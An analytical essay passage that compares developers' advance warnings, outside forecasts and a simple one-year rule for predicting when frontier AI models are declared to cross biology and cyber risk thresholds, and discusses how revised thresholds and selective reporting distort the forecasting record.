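We can judge outside predictions of threshold crossings by how much they improved on two simpler methods. One was to believe the developers, who often warned that a crossing was near before they decided whether it had happened. The other was to apply a mechanical rule that requires no knowledge of biology or hacking.

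### What the developers said in advance

In the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released on 24 February 2025, Anthropic saw "a substantial probability that our next model may require ASL-3 safeguards". That warning is hedged twice, and saying that a model may require safeguards is a weaker claim than saying it will cross the ASL-3 threshold. Anthropic also judged Claude 3.7 Sonnet itself to be "sufficiently far away" from the threshold. When it asked people to plan how to acquire a biological weapon with the model's help, every plan contained critical failures. Both judgements can be right if the steps between models are large.

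The next day OpenAI published the deep research card with its "on the cusp" statement about biology, and said it expected models to cross the High threshold "in the near future". It described that threshold as meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. OpenAI adopted almost the same wording two months later, so the April rewrite did little to make this warning less clear.

OpenAI repeated the warning in April and again on 18 June, when it wrote in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that it expected upcoming models to reach High. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Axios the same day that "some of the successors of our o3" would do so. Neither statement gave a date. On 10 December OpenAI issued a similar warning about cybersecurity, and Axios noted that the company had not said when the first High model would come or what type of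 model it would be.

Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold well below each of its critical capability levels, and a model that reaches the alert threshold triggers more frequent testing and earlier safeguards. In June 2025, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5* reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cyber uplift. The company considered it "possible" that a revision "in the next few months" would reach the critical level. On 1 August, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reported a second alert, for CBRN. The company needed more study to decide whether Deep Think had reached the critical level, and added safeguards in the meantime.

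| Warning | Date | Ruling that followed | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: next model may require ASL-3 | 24 February 2025 | Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, 22 May 2025 | 87 days |
| OpenAI: High in biology in the near future | 25 February 2025 | ChatGPT Agent treated as High, 17 July 2025 | 142 days |
| Google DeepMind: cyber level possible within months | June 2025 | Still below in February 2026 | None |
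| OpenAI: successors of o3 will be High in biology | 18 June 2025 | ChatGPT Agent, as above | 29 days |
| Google DeepMind: CBRN level under study | 1 August 2025 | Not reached, reported November 2025 | None |
| OpenAI: upcoming models likely High in cyber | 10 December 2025 | GPT-5.3-Codex treated as High, 5 February 2026 | 57 days |
| OpenAI: cannot rule out Critical in cyber | 7 August 2026 | Astra ruled Critical, 1 September 2026 | 25 days |

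OpenAI's biology warnings count as one success because a single ruling confirmed them all. Its cyber warning dates from November 2025, 79 days before the ruling, when it wrote in the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max card that it expected a crossing soon. The Astra announcement is the least impressive forecast because OpenAI had already begun testing the model it described.

### Why developers usually speak first

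OpenAI runs its risk tests while a model is still training, to get "early and regular snapshots" of what the model can do. Heidecke spoke 29 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, so he had probably seen early results from that model or a similar one. His forecast in Axios may have been partly a description of those results.

Developers also know the passing scores for their evaluations. Anthropic treats some of its evaluation thresholds as sensitive and shares them only with its outside testing partners, so a reader of the Claude 3.7 Sonnet card could not work out how close the model was to them. Developers can also see research before it is published. In November 2025, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) cited as evidence preliminary results from a laboratory trial with novices, apparently the 153-participant trial that Hong and colleagues published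 in 2026.

Their biggest advantage is that they make the ruling. After releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic decided to apply the stronger protections to its next most advanced model even if it had not determined that they were necessary. It gave two reasons: it wanted to be ready before the protections were required, and it wanted to start improving them through use. Once it had made that decision, its February warning was going to come true almost whatever the tests of Opus 4 showed. (Those tests did show a clear improvement, and some outside testers found Opus 4 qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Claude Sonnet 4, released the same day, did not come close to the threshold and stayed under the older protections.)

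Inside knowledge has limits, though. Google DeepMind also wrote in the June report that models developed before its next regular round of tests were unlikely to reach any of its levels, apart from cyber uplift. Within about two months, it could not rule out that a new model had reached the CBRN level. It later decided that Deep Think had not reached the level, so the June statement held, but the company had clearly not expected to be in doubt so soon. OpenAI's misjudgment of its research prototype in July 2026 was much more serious.

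### What outsiders added

The developers' own warnings usually beat outside predictions on timing. The AI 2025 survey closed 36 days before OpenAI's first biology warning, so its respondents lacked the most useful evidence. Metaculus forecasters had seen three such warnings by July 2025 but still did worse than someone who simply believed OpenAI would have, probably in part because of how their question was worded. In cyber, Irregular's remark about "growing evidence" came six days after OpenAI's December warning.

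Outsiders were earlier than OpenAI on the Critical cyber level. Calvin and Johnston made their claims 13 days before OpenAI first said publicly that it could not rule out Critical, a statement that Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. Righetti's 2024 doubts about o1-preview also came months before OpenAI's first biology warning, though they were not a forecast.

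Outsiders can also notice when a developer hasn't published a safety report. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without one. According to Fortune (2025), critics said this broke commitments the company had made to the US government and at an international summit. Relying on developers' warnings fails if a developer releases a model before documenting it. It also doesn't show whether a warning is exaggerated, which takes independent tests such as the novice trial.

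### A rule that needs no expertise

A simple rule is that every threshold a developer calls near will be declared crossed within a year. Each threshold counts once, the year starts at the first warning, and a precautionary ruling counts as a declaration.

The rule gets four hits: Anthropic's CBRN threshold, OpenAI's High in biology, and OpenAI's High and Critical in cyber. All four rulings came within five months, so a six-month rule would have done just as well, though it is easy to pick the right deadline in hindsight.

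It was wrong twice, both times about Google DeepMind. Gemini 3 Pro was still below the cyber level in November 2025, and its successor was still below it in February 2026, eight months after the warning, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026). The company does not appear to have announced a crossing in the remaining four months. On CBRN, Google DeepMind finished its analysis of Deep Think and concluded that it had not reached the level.

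Two cases, Anthropic's AI research threshold and CB-2, are not yet due, and Anthropic gave no clear warning about either. It did express doubts about how far its models are from these thresholds. If those doubts count as saying the thresholds are near, the rule predicts that Anthropic will declare both crossed by the end of 2027.

The rule was right in four of six cases. Treated as a 100% forecast each time, it has a Brier score of 2/6, or 0.33, which is worse than the 0.25 from saying 50% throughout. It was right every time for OpenAI and Anthropic. It did worse for Google DeepMind partly because OpenAI "expected" crossings while Google DeepMind called one "possible", and partly because Google DeepMind designed its alerts to go off well before the real threshold.

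Deep Think is hard to classify, but it seems right not to count it as a crossing, because Google DeepMind later reported that the model had not reached the threshold. On 1 August 2025, the company's position was nearly the same as Anthropic's on Opus 4 that May. Neither company could rule out that its model had reached a threshold, and both added safeguards while they kept testing. Someone who counts Opus 4 as a crossing could reasonably count Deep Think too, which would bring the rule's score to five out of six.

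The opposite change, accepting only rulings in which the developer asserted a crossing, leaves two hits, Astra's Critical ruling and OpenAI's High in cyber. The second counts because a model that meets Critical must also meet High, and OpenAI ruled on Astra 265 days after the December warning. Both biology warnings drop out because OpenAI was still only treating its models as High when the year ended, and Anthropic's later, firmer rulings came under CB-1, a threshold that did not exist until the day the year ended.

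So the rule predicts what companies will do much better than what their models can do. It predicted what OpenAI and Anthropic would do better than most of the outside forecasts did, but it would have given wrong predictions for Google DeepMind.

### Why "soon" is cheap

When capability keeps rising and the threshold stays fixed, a prediction that models will cross it "soon" can hardly fail, because "soon" sets no deadline.

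Suppose that each month there is a 10% chance that a developer will declare a certain threshold crossed, and that everybody knows this. The second column below shows the probabilities that a forecaster with no special insight would give. The third shows her Brier score if the crossing happened by the deadline, which is also the most that a better-informed forecaster could gain over her.

| Call | Chance of a crossing in time | Most a better forecaster could gain |
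|---|---|---|
| Within three months | 27% | 0.53 |
| Within a year | 72% | 0.08 |
| Within two years | 92% | 0.006 |

A confident prediction of a crossing within two years shows almost no forecasting skill, even if it is right. Being right with the same confidence about the next three months would have been impressive, because someone guessing with that confidence would have been badly wrong about three times in four.

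Naming a model makes a warning easier to test, as naming a date does. Anthropic's warning about "our next model" was the most specific of those that came true, because a release under the old safeguards would have counted against it. Heidecke's warning about "some of the successors of our o3" was much less likely to be proved wrong, since by mid-2025 that phrase covered most of what OpenAI was likely to build. OpenAI's December warning named no model, so the later release of GPT-5.2-Codex below High did not contradict it.

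Of the developers' warnings about future models, only Google DeepMind's gave a time frame ("next few months"), and it was the only one that events did not bear out. That should not count heavily against the company, because it said only that a crossing was possible and it gave readers a time frame they could check, which OpenAI did not do in biology or cyber. If people criticize the dated warning and praise the undated ones, developers will learn to leave out the dates.

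### How the record misleads

People remember correct calls better than failed ones. When Axios reported OpenAI's cyber warning in December 2025, it reminded readers that a similar biology warning in June had led to a High rating in July. Google DeepMind had also issued a cyber warning that June, and about six months later it had not reported a crossing. Axios had no reason to mention this in an article about OpenAI, and the bias usually arises this way, without anyone hiding anything. Coverage of a ruling gives reporters a reason to mention the warning that preceded it, which they lack when a warning comes to nothing. Any list of past warnings compiled afterwards therefore probably overrepresents successes, especially for outsiders, because a forgotten social media post is harder to find than the system cards on a developer's website.

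Developers also change thresholds before a prediction's deadline arrives. In June 2025, Google DeepMind's cyber threshold was a model that significantly assists with high-impact attacks and cuts their overall cost by a factor of ten or more. In September the company changed this to "sufficient uplift" for "additional expected harm at severe scale", which contains no number. Gemini 2.5 Pro had solved six of the 12 hard challenges on the company's main cyber benchmark, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the same 12. By then Google DeepMind had added 13 newer hard challenges, none of which Gemini 3 Pro completed from start to finish, and it ruled the model below the reworded threshold. Outsiders cannot tell whether Gemini 3 Pro would have reached the June threshold.

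The CBRN alert changed more visibly. Deep Think reached it in August, but Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the revised version in November, even though it scored higher than Deep Think on some of the biology tests and about the same on SecureBio's virology questions. Google DeepMind said the new framework was better calibrated to real-world harm. That may well be true, and the trial results would support a less alarmed view of biological risk. But a forecaster who had predicted in August that the next major Gemini model would also reach the alert was wrong at least partly because the alert had changed.

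*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the latest revision, dates the versions of the company's policy to May 2024, February 2025, September 2025 and April 2026. None of the first three lasted a year, so any one-year forecast made under them would have come due under a later version.

The third distortion is that a precautionary ruling may depend on things other than the model. A company that only has to decide it can't rule something out has a lot of discretion about when to stop trying. OpenAI announced its doubts about Astra soon after the critics' comments on Hugging Face, in a week when its own staff were telling a security conference that they had slowed testing to improve security. If public pressure had made OpenAI willing to act on less doubt, the critics would have helped to produce the event that seemed to prove them right. OpenAI's later evidence on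 Astra makes this unlikely to be the main explanation. No comparable evidence followed the 2025 biology rulings, so the same suspicion is harder to dismiss there.

Commercial motives could push a developer toward or away from a High or Critical label, which advertises a powerful model but delays sales. Altman's unhedged announcement that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached High in cyber was good advertising, but no public evidence shows that marketing influenced the classification.
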